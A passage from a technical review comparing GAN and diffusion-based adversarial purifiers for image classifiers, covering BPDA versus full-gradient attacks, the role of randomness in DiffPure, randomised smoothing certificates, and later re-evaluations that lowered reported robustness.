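The glasses task has a different weakness, because few people in these photographs wear glasses (about 6.5% in CelebA as a whole). If the test images are similar, a purifier that erased every pair of glasses would still leave a perfect classifier with a standard accuracy of about 93.5%, very close to the scores of the encoder and DiffPure. Nie and colleagues don't give separate figures for people with and without glasses, so it isn't clear whether the purifiers erased them. The smiling task is more informative because about half of the faces in CelebA are smiling, so a purifier could not score well by removing every smile.

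### Did BPDA test each purifier equally hard?

A comparison under one attack is fair only if the attack works about equally well on all the defences. BPDA usually approximates the purifier's gradient with that of the identity function. This approximation is known to be poor for DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues measured accuracy about 11 points higher under BPDA with EOT than under AutoAttack with full gradients.

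The identity function can be just as misleading for a GAN. For example, a generator might have a single latent number z and produce only two-pixel images with equal values, (z, z). The nearest such image to any input has both pixels set to the input's average. The classifier might label an image "smiling" when three times the left pixel minus twice the right pixel exceeds 105. The original image is (100, 100), which scores 100, and the attack budget is 8.

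BPDA ignores the averaging, so it raises the left pixel and lowers the right one, giving (108, 92), which would score 140 without a purifier. The purifier averages this back to (100, 100), and the attack makes no progress however long it runs. An attack using the true gradient accounts for the averaging and raises both pixels. The purifier leaves (108, 108) unchanged, so the score is 108 and the classifier mislabels the image.

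A richer generator that could also produce (108, 92) would be easier to attack with BPDA, because its projection would be closer to the identity function. The attack should therefore work best against purifiers that copy their input faithfully. This suggests a second possible explanation for the CelebA-HQ results. The VAE and the combined method may score worse than the encoder and DiffPure partly because BPDA works better against them.

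In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined why BPDA struggles with diffusion purifiers. They gave clean images to several purifiers and mapped how the outputs differed from the inputs. Simple blurring filters and JPEG compression kept most of the image's structure. Diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes even though there was no perturbation to remove, so the identity function approximates them poorly.

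Their attack results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples using a three-step diffusion purifier as the surrogate, then tested them on eight other purifiers, each placed in front of the same ImageNet classifier. One version of the attack replaced the surrogate's gradient with the identity, as in BPDA, and another used the surrogate's real gradient. Both versions used the same surrogate, budget of 4/255 and number of attack steps. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so higher numbers mean weaker defences.

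| Purifier under test | Identity stand-in | Real gradient of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian filter | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 15.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense (diffusion) | 22.6 | 69.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 64.0 | 91.2 |

Using the real gradient instead of the identity stand-in raises the attack's success rate by about a fifth against the mean filter and fourfold against DiffPure. An evaluation that used only the stand-in would have made DiffPure look almost immune to the attack.

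The attacker in these tests never had access to the gradients of the purifier under test, so the results do not measure DiffPure's robustness to a direct white-box attack. The surrogate was also a diffusion purifier, which probably made its real gradient more effective against other diffusion purifiers. BPDA's approximation fits some diffusion purifiers much better than others, and BPDA does better against SSNI than against JPEG. SSNI adjusts the amount of noise to each image, so it may alter some images much less than DiffPure does.

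Wang and colleagues list Defense-GAN and APE-GAN among earlier purifiers but did not test either, so the best evidence of how well BPDA's stand-in suits GAN purifiers comes from attacks on Defense-GAN on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 55% with BPDA, and Ilyas and colleagues later reduced it to 3% at the same budget by searching over latent codes. BPDA had overestimated Defense-GAN's robustness by at least 52 points, compared with at least 11 for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The datasets and norms differ too much for a precise comparison, but these results give no reason to think that BPDA is harder on GAN purifiers than on diffusion purifiers in general.

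That latent-code search would be difficult to repeat on CelebA-HQ. It needs a generated image that stays within the attack budget, so no pixel can differ from the photograph by more than 16 brightness levels. Even good GAN inversions rarely match hair and background that closely.

The encoder has a simpler weakness. It is an ordinary network that runs once, as does the generator after it, so an attacker can follow the true gradient through both with little compute. Carlini and Wagner did this to APE-GAN in 2017 and fooled it on every image they tried. Attacking the encoder method did not require BPDA, which makes its 75.00% on glasses the least reliable number in the CelebA-HQ table.

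DiffPure's scores on faces would also fall under full gradients. If they fell by the same 11 points as on CIFAR-10, DiffPure at t* = 0.5 would still beat the encoder, scoring about 80% against 75.00% on glasses and about 48% against 40.40% on smiling, though 48% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The actual drop could be larger, because DiffPure changes an image much more at t* = 0.5 than at t* = 0.1, so the identity function should approximate it even less well. But the encoder's scores would fall too, and probably further, because its gradient is easy to compute. Diffusion's lead in this test is therefore more likely real than not, but its size is very uncertain.

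Nie and colleagues reported only BPDA results for CelebA-HQ, though they had the tools for a better comparison. They used the adjoint method to attack DiffPure with full gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they could have run the same AutoAttack on the encoder with ordinary gradients.

### GANs as purifiers after DiffPure

Interest in GAN purifiers dropped sharply after 2022. Wang and colleagues' table of purifiers lists twelve from 2022 or later, eleven that use diffusion models and one that uses a VAE. The only GAN purifiers in the table, Defense-GAN and APE-GAN, are older. The table is incomplete, but it reflects what the field was working on, and researchers who have stopped building GAN purifiers have little reason to compare them with diffusion purifiers.

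One of the eleven, *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, a 2025 conference paper by Park, Park and colleagues, uses a GAN in some of its experiments. Its purifier, PuriFlow, doubles the image's width and height with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail, then shrinks the image to its original size and passes it to DiffPure. One of the super-resolution networks they tried was ESRGAN, whose generator was trained against a discriminator to produce sharp images. ESRGAN takes the image itself as input, as APE-GAN does, so it needs no latent code or inversion.

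Park and colleagues tested ESRGAN and the diffusion model separately and together to find out what each contributes. They used ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classifier and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Purifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 0.00% |
| ESRGAN | 73.68% | 30.70% |
| Diffusion | 74.52% | 38.37% |
| ESRGAN, then diffusion | 74.00% | 49.92% |

Diffusion beats the GAN by 7.67 points on attacked images and does slightly better on clean ones. Another table in the same paper gives diffusion 38.87% in what appears to be the same test. According to the supplement to *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, this test used all 50,000 validation images, so sampling error is negligible. Running ESRGAN two or three times in a row raised its robust accuracy, but the gains soon levelled off, and standard accuracy fell with each round.

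The attack was PGD on the classifier alone, so the scores measure only how well each purifier disrupts a perturbation designed for an undefended classifier. APE-GAN had done well in similar tests before Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly.

Park and colleagues also ran the diffusion model well below its usual strength, noising each image for only 10 of the model's 1,000 steps, compared with DiffPure's usual 150 on ImageNet. On the standard schedule, 10 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 5.5 brightness levels, while the attacker can change each value by up to 4. For DiffPure at its usual strength, Nie and colleagues report 67.01% accuracy with the same type of classifier and the same attack budget, under an AutoAttack that also targeted only the classifier. The two tests used different attacks and different numbers of images, but the difference of nearly 29 points between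 them suggests that the 7.67-point gap greatly understates what diffusion can do against this kind of attacker. The stronger setting lowers standard accuracy further, to 67.79%.

The table shows that the two purifiers work better together than either does alone. Park and colleagues explain this by comparing the features that a separate network, VGG-19, extracts from clean and purified images. Its early layers respond to fine details such as edges and textures, and super-resolution restored these details better than diffusion did at any noise level they tried. Diffusion is more effective overall but loses fine detail, so repairing some of the damage with super-resolution first gives it a better starting point.

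There is little sign that the GAN itself matters to this improvement. With 90 steps of diffusion and an attack on the classifier alone, PuriFlow reaches 68.75% robust accuracy with ESRGAN and between 68.72% and 69.47% with three super-resolution networks trained without a discriminator. Wavelet denoising, a conventional image-processing method with no generative model, gives 68.63%. The choice of clean-up method still matters, because two other conventional denoisers, total variance minimisation and non-local means, give only 56.96% and 62.67%.

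Park and colleagues also offer a geometric argument similar to the one for Defense-GAN. They claim that enlarging and then shrinking an attacked image moves it towards the manifold of natural images by removing the part of the perturbation that points off the manifold. The proof assumes an ideal super-resolution network, for which enlarging and shrinking a clean image returns the same image. This assumption does not determine what happens to a perturbation, since a procedure that returned every input unchanged, perturbation included, would also satisfy it. The evidence for super-resolution therefore has to come from the experiments.

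PuriFlow's experiments include adaptive attacks, among them AutoAttack, but these do not help to compare GANs with diffusion because Park and colleagues replaced ESRGAN in the adaptive tests with MDSR, a network that needs less compute and is trained without a discriminator. Neither their study nor the CelebA-HQ test attacked both a GAN purifier and a diffusion purifier with full gradients.

Two of PuriFlow's scores under adaptive attack also look suspicious. On CIFAR-10, with the same classifier and budget, it keeps 83.00% accuracy under BPDA with EOT but 87.10% under AutoAttack. DiffPure's accuracy instead falls from 81.40% to 70.64%, as expected when an attacker replaces a crude approximation of the gradients with the real ones. An attack with better information should not do worse, so the 87.10% probably means that AutoAttack missed adversarial examples it could have found.

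## Whether the gain comes from the generative model or from randomness

DiffPure beat the best GAN purifier on faces, StyleGAN2 with an encoder, by about 15 points. DiffPure's output also changes from run to run, whereas the GAN purifier always returns the same image for the same input. Either the better generative model or the randomness could explain the lead, and Nie and colleagues gave both as reasons to expect diffusion models to purify well.

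The gain may come from the generative model, since diffusion models seem to lack the main faults of earlier ones. They generate better images than GANs and assign high probability to real images they haven't seen, which suggests less mode collapse. A purifier that uses a diffusion model should therefore return an image the classifier recognises, whatever the attacker did to the input.

Randomness could explain the gain because the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the purifier draws its noise. A perturbation that works against one draw may fail against the next. On this view, the purifier may remove very little of the perturbation and still score well, because the attacker can't predict what it will do to the image.

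### One network, three samplers

Nie and colleagues ran the same diffusion model in three ways on CIFAR-10 and attacked each version with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Sampler | Initial noise | Noise in later steps | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Yes | Yes | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| Deterministic | Yes | No | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Langevin | No | Yes | 87.36% | 38.54% |

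The deterministic sampler adds noise to the image up to the same timestep as DiffPure but then follows a fixed path back, so the only randomness comes from the initial noise. Removing the noise from the reverse steps lowers robust accuracy by 31 points and raises standard accuracy slightly.

Better knowledge of natural images can't explain that difference, because both versions use the same network. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, prove the stronger result that if the score function is exact, the deterministic sampler, the random one and a range of mixtures between them produce the same distribution of images at every noise level. The theorem that noise shrinks the gap between clean and attacked images can't explain the difference either, because it concerns only the initial noising, which is identical in the two versions.

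Randomness by itself is not enough to produce the gain. The Langevin sampler, which uses only the score function for clean images, adds fresh noise at every step and still does no better than the deterministic sampler.

Comparing DiffPure with the deterministic sampler isolates the effect of adding noise in the reverse steps. It doesn't measure the effect of randomness as a whole, because the deterministic version still starts from a randomly noised image. It also doesn't show that the noise added in the reverse steps removes perturbations, since that noise may only have made the defence harder for AutoAttack to break.

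Some evidence supports that last possibility. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with a smaller diffusion network and a PGD attack that averages its gradients over ten runs. The fully random version kept 47.27% accuracy and the one with deterministic reverse steps kept 42.19%, a gap of five points, down from 31. The networks and samplers differ somewhat, but much of the original gap probably arose because AutoAttack handles noisy gradients poorly.

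Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the noise in the reverse steps on MNIST. Robust accuracy rose from 90.51% with no noise to 93.36% at three quarters of the usual strength, then fell slightly to 92.98% at full strength. Standard accuracy stayed near 99% throughout. They also point out that if the purifier uses no randomness at all, following the deterministic path both up to the noised image and back, it restores its input exactly, including the perturbation.

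### An attacker who knows the draws

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the purifier's random numbers to find out how much the initial noise contributes. Computers usually generate noise from a starting value called a seed, and an attacker who learned the seed could reproduce all of it. The attacker can then treat the purifier as a deterministic function and follow its exact gradient.

They tested attackers on CIFAR-10 who knew the random draws used to noise the image, the draws used in the reverse steps, or both. The version with deterministic reverse steps lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew the initial noise. If that noise protected the classifier by obscuring the perturbation, knowing its values should have helped the attacker little, since the noise was still there. The fully random version kept a large part of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial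 noise, and lost most of it only when the attacker knew both sets of draws.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers mainly evade the most effective attack direction. They plotted the classifier's loss around 128 test images. The loss rises steeply in the direction that an attacker who knows the random draws would choose, and much more gently in the direction found by averaging over many draws. This is because the steep direction changes from run to run, so the average matches none of them well. For adversarially trained classifiers, the loss stays fairly flat in every direction.

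A second experiment shows that training can increase the generative model's own contribution to robustness. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models on perturbations designed to mislead a classifier after denoising. They first reshaped each perturbation so that its values followed a Gaussian distribution, like the noise the model was already trained to remove. DiffPure's accuracy under their averaged attack rose from 55.96% to 62.11%, with no loss of standard accuracy. Extra training on clean images did not produce this gain in a similar model, so the improvement came from the perturbations. The fine-tuned models also did better when the attacker knew the random draws, where the added robustness can't come from unpredictability. On ImageNet the gain was only about one percentage point.

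Most attackers would not know the random draws, and white-box tests do not usually assume that they do. A defender who keeps the seed secret can legitimately rely on the protection this gives, just as anyone can rely on a secret password. The test therefore shows where the robustness comes from, but its low scores do not measure DiffPure's accuracy in normal use.

### Purified images end up further from the originals

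*How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (Liu and Wei, 2025) evaluates both explanations quantitatively. It begins with the most natural account of purification, that it moves an attacked image back towards the clean one.

Purification moves adversarial images further from the originals. On CIFAR-10, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 left images at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals. After purification with the usual amount of noise, the distance was 3.65, and the largest change to any single value had grown from 8 brightness levels to about 81. Distances also grew on ImageNet, under several attacks, and when only the reverse steps were run, without the initial noising. The purified images also scored lower on a measure of structural similarity, so the effect isn't just a result of measuring distance pixel by pixel.

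The attack has little effect on how far purified images end up from the originals. After purification, images with harmless random noise of the same maximum size were 3.60 from the originals, almost exactly as far as the attacked images. The purifier brought images closer to the originals only when the added noise was much larger, for example reducing the distance from 16.1 to 9.3.

The result rules out the idea that the purifier works by reducing the total change to the image. A purified image can be far from the original and still show a recognisable frog, and standard accuracy in these tests was about 86%.

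Liu and Wei then separated the effect of the noise from the effect of the input. They took 50 images, made 50 slightly different versions of each, and purified every version with 50 different noise draws, which gave 125,000 purified images. The noise accounted for about 170 times as much of the output variance as the differences between inputs did.

With the noise held fixed, however, slightly different versions of an image started at an average distance of 1.00 from their common centre and finished at 0.24. The purifier moved them all a long way, but to nearly the same place. Liu and Wei call this place the anchor point, which is the image the purifier would return for the clean input under that draw of noise. A new draw moves the anchor point, but neighbouring images still contract around it.

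### What remains when the noise is fixed

Liu and Wei next attacked the purifier and tested it with the same noise. The table shows accuracy under four attacks. The CIFAR-10 tests use 1,000 images and full gradients. The ImageNet tests use 200 images, a budget of 4/255 and BPDA, because full gradients needed more computing power than Liu and Wei had.

| What the attack optimises against | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
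|---|---|---|
| One known draw, but the test uses another | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| A new draw at every step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| The average over 15 draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| The same draw as in the test | 23.7% | 29.5% |

An attack fitted to one random draw does very little damage under another. The perturbations for two different draws were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08. Averaging over draws helps the attacker, but the resulting direction still had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best direction for the draw used in the test.

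When the attacker knows the noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 59.3% to 23.7%, so about 36 points of the robustness in this test depend on the attacker not knowing the noise, and about 24 points do not. The ImageNet figure of 29.5% is probably too high, because BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers.

Liu and Wei argue that averaging gives a suboptimal attack because it targets the average of many purifiers, while the test uses only one. That is true if the aim is to fool a particular run. But an attacker who doesn't know which noise will be drawn can only try to find a perturbation that works on as many draws as possible, and averaging is a reasonable way to do so. With enough draws and steps, it measures the robustness of a purifier whose noise is secret. The fixed-noise score measures how robust the purifier would be if its noise were not secret.

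### Compression as an explanation for the rest

Liu and Wei attribute the remaining 24 points to the contraction around the anchor point. For a small perturbation a and a fixed draw ξ, the purifier g behaves approximately like this:

g_ξ(x + a) ≈ g_ξ(x) + J · a

The first term on the right is the anchor point. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each output value changes with each input value. If J shrinks most perturbations, the attacker has a smaller region around the anchor point to search for a mistake. The compression rate is the size of a perturbation after purification divided by its size before, so a lower rate means more shrinkage.

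They compared three samplers with the noise fixed. The rates in the table are for random perturbations on CIFAR-10.

| Sampler | Compression rate | Accuracy, attacker knows the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Initial noise, deterministic reverse steps | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| Initial noise, random reverse steps | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| No initial noise, random reverse steps | 0.195 | 34.9% |

Accuracy rose as compression became stronger, including when the number of steps was varied. With the usual initial noise, a purifier run for 10 steps had a compression rate of 0.552 and 0.1% accuracy, while one run for 200 steps had a rate of 0.187 and 39.5% accuracy. The points lie close to an S-shaped curve, and attacking the undefended classifier with progressively smaller budgets gives a similar curve. This is consistent with the idea that compression reduces the attacker's effective budget.

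Skipping the initial noise made the purifier more robust to an attacker who knew the random draws, and with 200 steps this version reached 46.5% (last row of the table). This result is hard to reconcile with the original account of DiffPure. If the initial noise worked by masking the perturbation, leaving it out should have made the purifier less robust.

Compression can't fully explain robustness, though, because attackers don't use random perturbations. For the sampler with a compression rate of 0.231, the perturbations that PGD found had a rate of 0.80 when the attack failed and 0.99 when it succeeded, so the purifier barely shrank the successful ones. The purifier's Jacobian shows how this can happen. More than 90% of its singular values, which measure how much the purifier stretches or shrinks different directions, were below 0.25, but 1.3% were above 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation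 therefore grows in about 40 of 3,072 directions, and an attacker with exact gradients can look for them. The compression rate predicts robustness well across these purifiers and takes little compute to measure because it needs no gradients, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case.

These results also make the model's contribution look harder to separate from that of randomness. The purifier can make random changes three times the size of the attack without ruining the picture because the diffusion model turns the heavily altered image into one the classifier still gets right about 86% of the time. With a worse model, the purifier would have to use less noise or lose more standard accuracy.

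### Realistic images without any noise

Testing purifiers that use no randomness would show more clearly whether the gain comes from the generative model. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied such purifiers in *Keep It Real*. Each is an image codec that compresses and decompresses the image before classification. Lossy compression discards fine detail, which may include some of the perturbation.

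One can judge a codec by distortion, the average distance between each reconstruction and its original, or by realism, how closely the whole set of reconstructions resembles natural images. A blurred photograph of a tree may have low distortion but poor realism. A realistic codec fills in plausible leaves, even if they aren't the original ones.

Two of the codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting, so the same network can produce both kinds of reconstruction. For a third comparison, Räber and colleagues paired Hyperprior, a codec trained for low distortion, with the more realistic HiFiC. They describe the codecs as variational autoencoders and say they are deterministic. HiFiC's decoder was also trained against a discriminator, as a GAN's generator is, so these results partly involve GAN-style training. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ budget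 of 4/255, under the most effective attack the team found for each codec.

| Codec | Standard, low realism | Robust, low realism | Standard, high realism | Robust, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 78.73% | 0.98% | 61.53% | 11.83% |
| MRIC | 52.80% | 26.68% | 63.06% | 39.00% |
| CRDR | 46.02% | 16.30% | 61.72% | 34.50% |

The realistic version is more robust in all three pairs. For MRIC and CRDR it also has higher standard accuracy, which explains part of the gain, since an image that the system misclassifies without an attack can't count as robust. It doesn't explain the whole gain, because with CRDR the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack also rises, from about 35% at low realism to about 56% at high realism. HiFiC is more robust than Hyperprior despite much lower standard accuracy.

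Most of these attacks ran for only ten steps, and longer ones reduced accuracy far more. After 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy was 7.68% at low realism and 19.22% at high realism. High realism still more than doubled accuracy, but both figures are low.

Räber and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found one clear case. Hyperprior kept 78.84% accuracy under a white-box attack and did just as well when they replaced its gradient with random numbers, so the gradient had been no help to the attack. When they instead used the gradient of a separate network trained to imitate the codec, accuracy fell to 0.98%. CRDR didn't show this pattern at the same budget, since its own gradients gave the stronger attack. However, its loss surface was about six times as rough as the bare classifier's at both realism settings. Gradient masking may therefore inflate the scores at both settings, but it doesn't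 obviously explain the difference between them.

This is the best evidence that producing natural-looking images makes a purifier harder to attack, because no hidden noise is involved. But it comes from codecs, and two findings about diffusion models suggest otherwise. Liu and Wei found that the deterministic sampler brought the set of attacked images closest to the set of clean ones, as measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance), yet had the lowest robustness of their three samplers. Zhang and colleagues ran the same model for 25 steps with a cruder and a better numerical method. Images generated from scratch had an FID of 22.4 with the cruder method and 3.7 with the better one (lower is better), but robust accuracy was nearly the same, at 88.04% and 88.07%.

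The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because the purified images may have been equally good in both cases. A purifier starts from a lightly noised photograph, so it accumulates much less numerical error than a model generating an image from pure noise. The robust accuracy of 88% also suggests that the attack was easy, since DiffPure scored about as high when the attacker ignored the purifier.

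Realism in the codecs also doesn't help every classifier. Räber and colleagues put CRDR, at high quality and high realism, in front of 11 of the most robust classifiers on RobustBench, and it lowered the accuracy of all 11.

### The setting where noise gives a proof

All the scores so far depend on the strength of the attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this by using noise to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction.

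The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with f, and returns the most common label. Suppose that f gives the top label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

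R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because the perturbation is small compared with the spread of the noise. The noisy copies of the clean image and of the perturbed one therefore overlap so much that no function of them, however irregular, can give very different answers on average. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's gradients.

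Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification uses a cautious lower bound estimated from samples, which limits the radius R. If 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same label and the accepted risk of error is 0.1%, the lower bound on p_A is 0.9993 and R is about 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can be certified beyond a radius of 0.8, even if the classifier never makes a mistake.

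An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, so it helps to remove the noise first. The proof still holds, because the denoiser and the classifier together are just another f. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and an existing image classifier after it, without retraining either. They chose the timestep at which the diffusion model expects the same ratio of noise to image as smoothing requires:

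σ² = (1 − α) / α

On ImageNet, they certified 71.1% of 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 82.8%. The best earlier result by any method was 57%, and an earlier version of the same idea with specially trained denoisers had reached 33%. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy further. The certified share fell to 54.3% at a radius of 1, 29.5% at 2 and 13.1% at 3, where some rival methods did better.

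Some of the improvement came from a stronger classifier. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 63.0% with a transformer pretrained on a larger dataset and 55.7% with a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Carlini and colleagues also tested the denoiser separately. They trained one copy of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model at a single noise level of 0.5 and another over the full range. With the same noise and classifier, accuracy on denoised images was 60.1% with the first and 72.3% with the second, so the 12-point gain came from the model rather than from the randomness.

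They used the diffusion network's first estimate of the clean image, instead of taking many small reverse steps as DiffPure does. This estimate was blurry, but classifiers recognised it more often than the sharp image produced by the full random process. That process tended to add convincing details that weren't in the original. An advanced deterministic sampler with 18 steps did better still. At σ = 0.5, one CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 73.0% of the sampler's images, compared with 64.0% of the single estimates.

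That result weakens one explanation Nie and colleagues gave for their ablation. Citing randomised smoothing, they suggested that the deterministic sampler was more vulnerable because it contains less randomness. But the proof for randomised smoothing relies only on the noise added to the input, and their deterministic version had the same input noise as DiffPure.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces some of the lost accuracy to errors in the diffusion model's noise estimates, which make denoised images look unfamiliar to the classifier. Training the classifier to tolerate these errors, rather than leaving it unchanged, produced what the paper reports as the best certified accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) certify a long denoising process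 that the input guides throughout. They treat each step as a private release of information about the image, and use results from differential privacy to bound how much all the steps together can reveal about a small change to it. They report gains in both certified and standard accuracy on ImageNet.

### Why the proof does not cover DiffPure

DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise to its input and then denoises it, so one might expect to get the guarantee for nothing. But the guarantee belongs to a majority vote over thousands of noisy copies, and DiffPure classifies one. For a single copy, the same mathematics gives only a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer:

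Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖a‖/σ)

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, DiffPure's noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.17. If DiffPure labels a clean image correctly on 90% of runs, an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 could in theory reduce that to 5%.

A vote would help with perturbations of that size, although the correct label would have to win on about 99.8% of runs. It wouldn't help with the ℓ∞ attacks behind DiffPure's best-known scores. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, about ten times σ, while even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 3.8σ. The mismatch is greater on ImageNet, where a certified radius of 0.5 covers a change of about a third of a brightness level to every value, while the usual attacks can change every value by 4 levels. The certified 71.1% and DiffPure's 40.93% under attack therefore measure different things.

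*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, raises two other objections to smoothing. First, a certificate based on samples can be wrong, usually in fewer than 0.1% of cases, which the paper argues is still too high for security-critical uses. Second, certification already takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, and reducing the risk of error requires even more.

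The proof doesn't require a diffusion model, so a GAN could in principle serve as the denoiser, though none of the certified defences in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues uses one. Defense-GAN would be a poor candidate because its search is too slow. At 2,000 gradient steps per copy, certifying one image with 10,000 copies would take 20 million steps. Its random starting codes wouldn't provide a certificate either, because the proof needs noise in the image itself. A GAN that restores an image in one pass, as APE-GAN does, would be fast enough, but it would have to learn to remove heavy Gaussian noise, which a diffusion model already does.

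## How much of the reported robustness survives stronger attacks

DiffPure has no robustness certificate, so its reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Defense-GAN scored almost 99% on MNIST until attackers bypassed its search loop. Diffusion purifiers also force an attacker to differentiate through a long calculation, and since 2023 at least five research groups have tried to do this more accurately than Nie and colleagues did. All of them measured a lower robust accuracy. They disagree about how much lower, largely because the defence gives different answers on different runs, which makes it debatable what counts as a successful attack.

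### What makes the gradient hard to compute

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) count thousands of layers between the input and the classifier, because DiffPure repeatedly runs a network of tens of layers. Without checkpointing, the gradient needs memory proportional to the number of denoising steps. On the graphics card they used, an earlier attack of this kind could not reach 30 steps, while DiffPure takes about 100 on CIFAR-10.

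Even when memory is sufficient, depth can make the gradient hard to use, because it passes back through every layer and each one can shrink or enlarge it. If each layer shrank it by 1%, a thousand layers would leave about 0.004% of it. EOT multiplies the computation, because the attacker has to repeat the whole process for many runs.

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which reconstructs earlier images by working back from the final one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that their 70.64% came from AutoAttack with a gradient estimated this way. The method is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim (2023) point out in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver.

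A toy purifier shows how the solver can go wrong. Suppose each step shrinks a pixel value by 10%, so a value of 1 becomes 0.35 after ten steps. To go back, a simple solver enlarges the value by 10% at each step, but after ten steps it reaches only 0.90. With 100 steps each way, it would reach 0.37 instead of 1. The attacker then computes the gradient at images the purifier never produced. Shorter steps reduce the error, but a diffusion model's score function becomes very large as the noise approaches zero, so the end of the purification is especially hard to retrace.

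Lee and Kim found a case where the adjoint method made a useless defence look useful. SODEF, which contains no diffusion model, adds a differential equation to an existing classifier. The classifier alone scored 53.69% under AutoAttack. With SODEF it scored 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but only 49.28% when the attack used ordinary ones, so SODEF had made the classifier less robust.

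### The re-evaluations of 2023

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones. The attacker differentiates through a version with few steps, which fits in memory, and then tests the adversarial image on the full purifier. Because the two versions are very similar, the exact gradient of the one with few steps approximates the gradient of the full purifier.

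On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 74.38% under PGD with EOT when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used the surrogate. Both scores come from the same type of attack, so the 27.5-point drop comes from the gradient. Other purifiers fell further from their BPDA scores. GDMP, which guides the reverse process with the input, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and the score-based purifier by Yoon and colleagues from 66.91% to 33.48%.

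The choice of attack also mattered. With surrogate gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim therefore recommend evaluating diffusion purifiers using PGD with EOT, with gradients of the full process if memory allows and surrogate gradients otherwise. DiffPure did much better against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, with robust accuracy of 81.70% under AutoAttack and 79.45% under PGD with EOT, about the same as the 78.58% in the original paper.

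DiffAttack, published the same year, dealt with memory and depth separately. Kang and colleagues saved memory with a form of checkpointing, which let them differentiate through as many as 1,000 steps. To deal with depth, they gave the attack a second objective, which tries to push the partly denoised image at intermediate steps away from the equally noisy image produced while noise was being added. The gradient of this objective doesn't have to pass through the whole calculation, and an image pushed away like this is more likely to be misclassified.

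On CIFAR-10, DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 78.58% to 64.06% under ℓ2 attacks. At half the ℓ∞ budget, the drop was smaller, from 82.81% to 71.88%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy across three classifiers fell from 40.93–44.39% to 28.13–32.81%.

### Errors in the attack code

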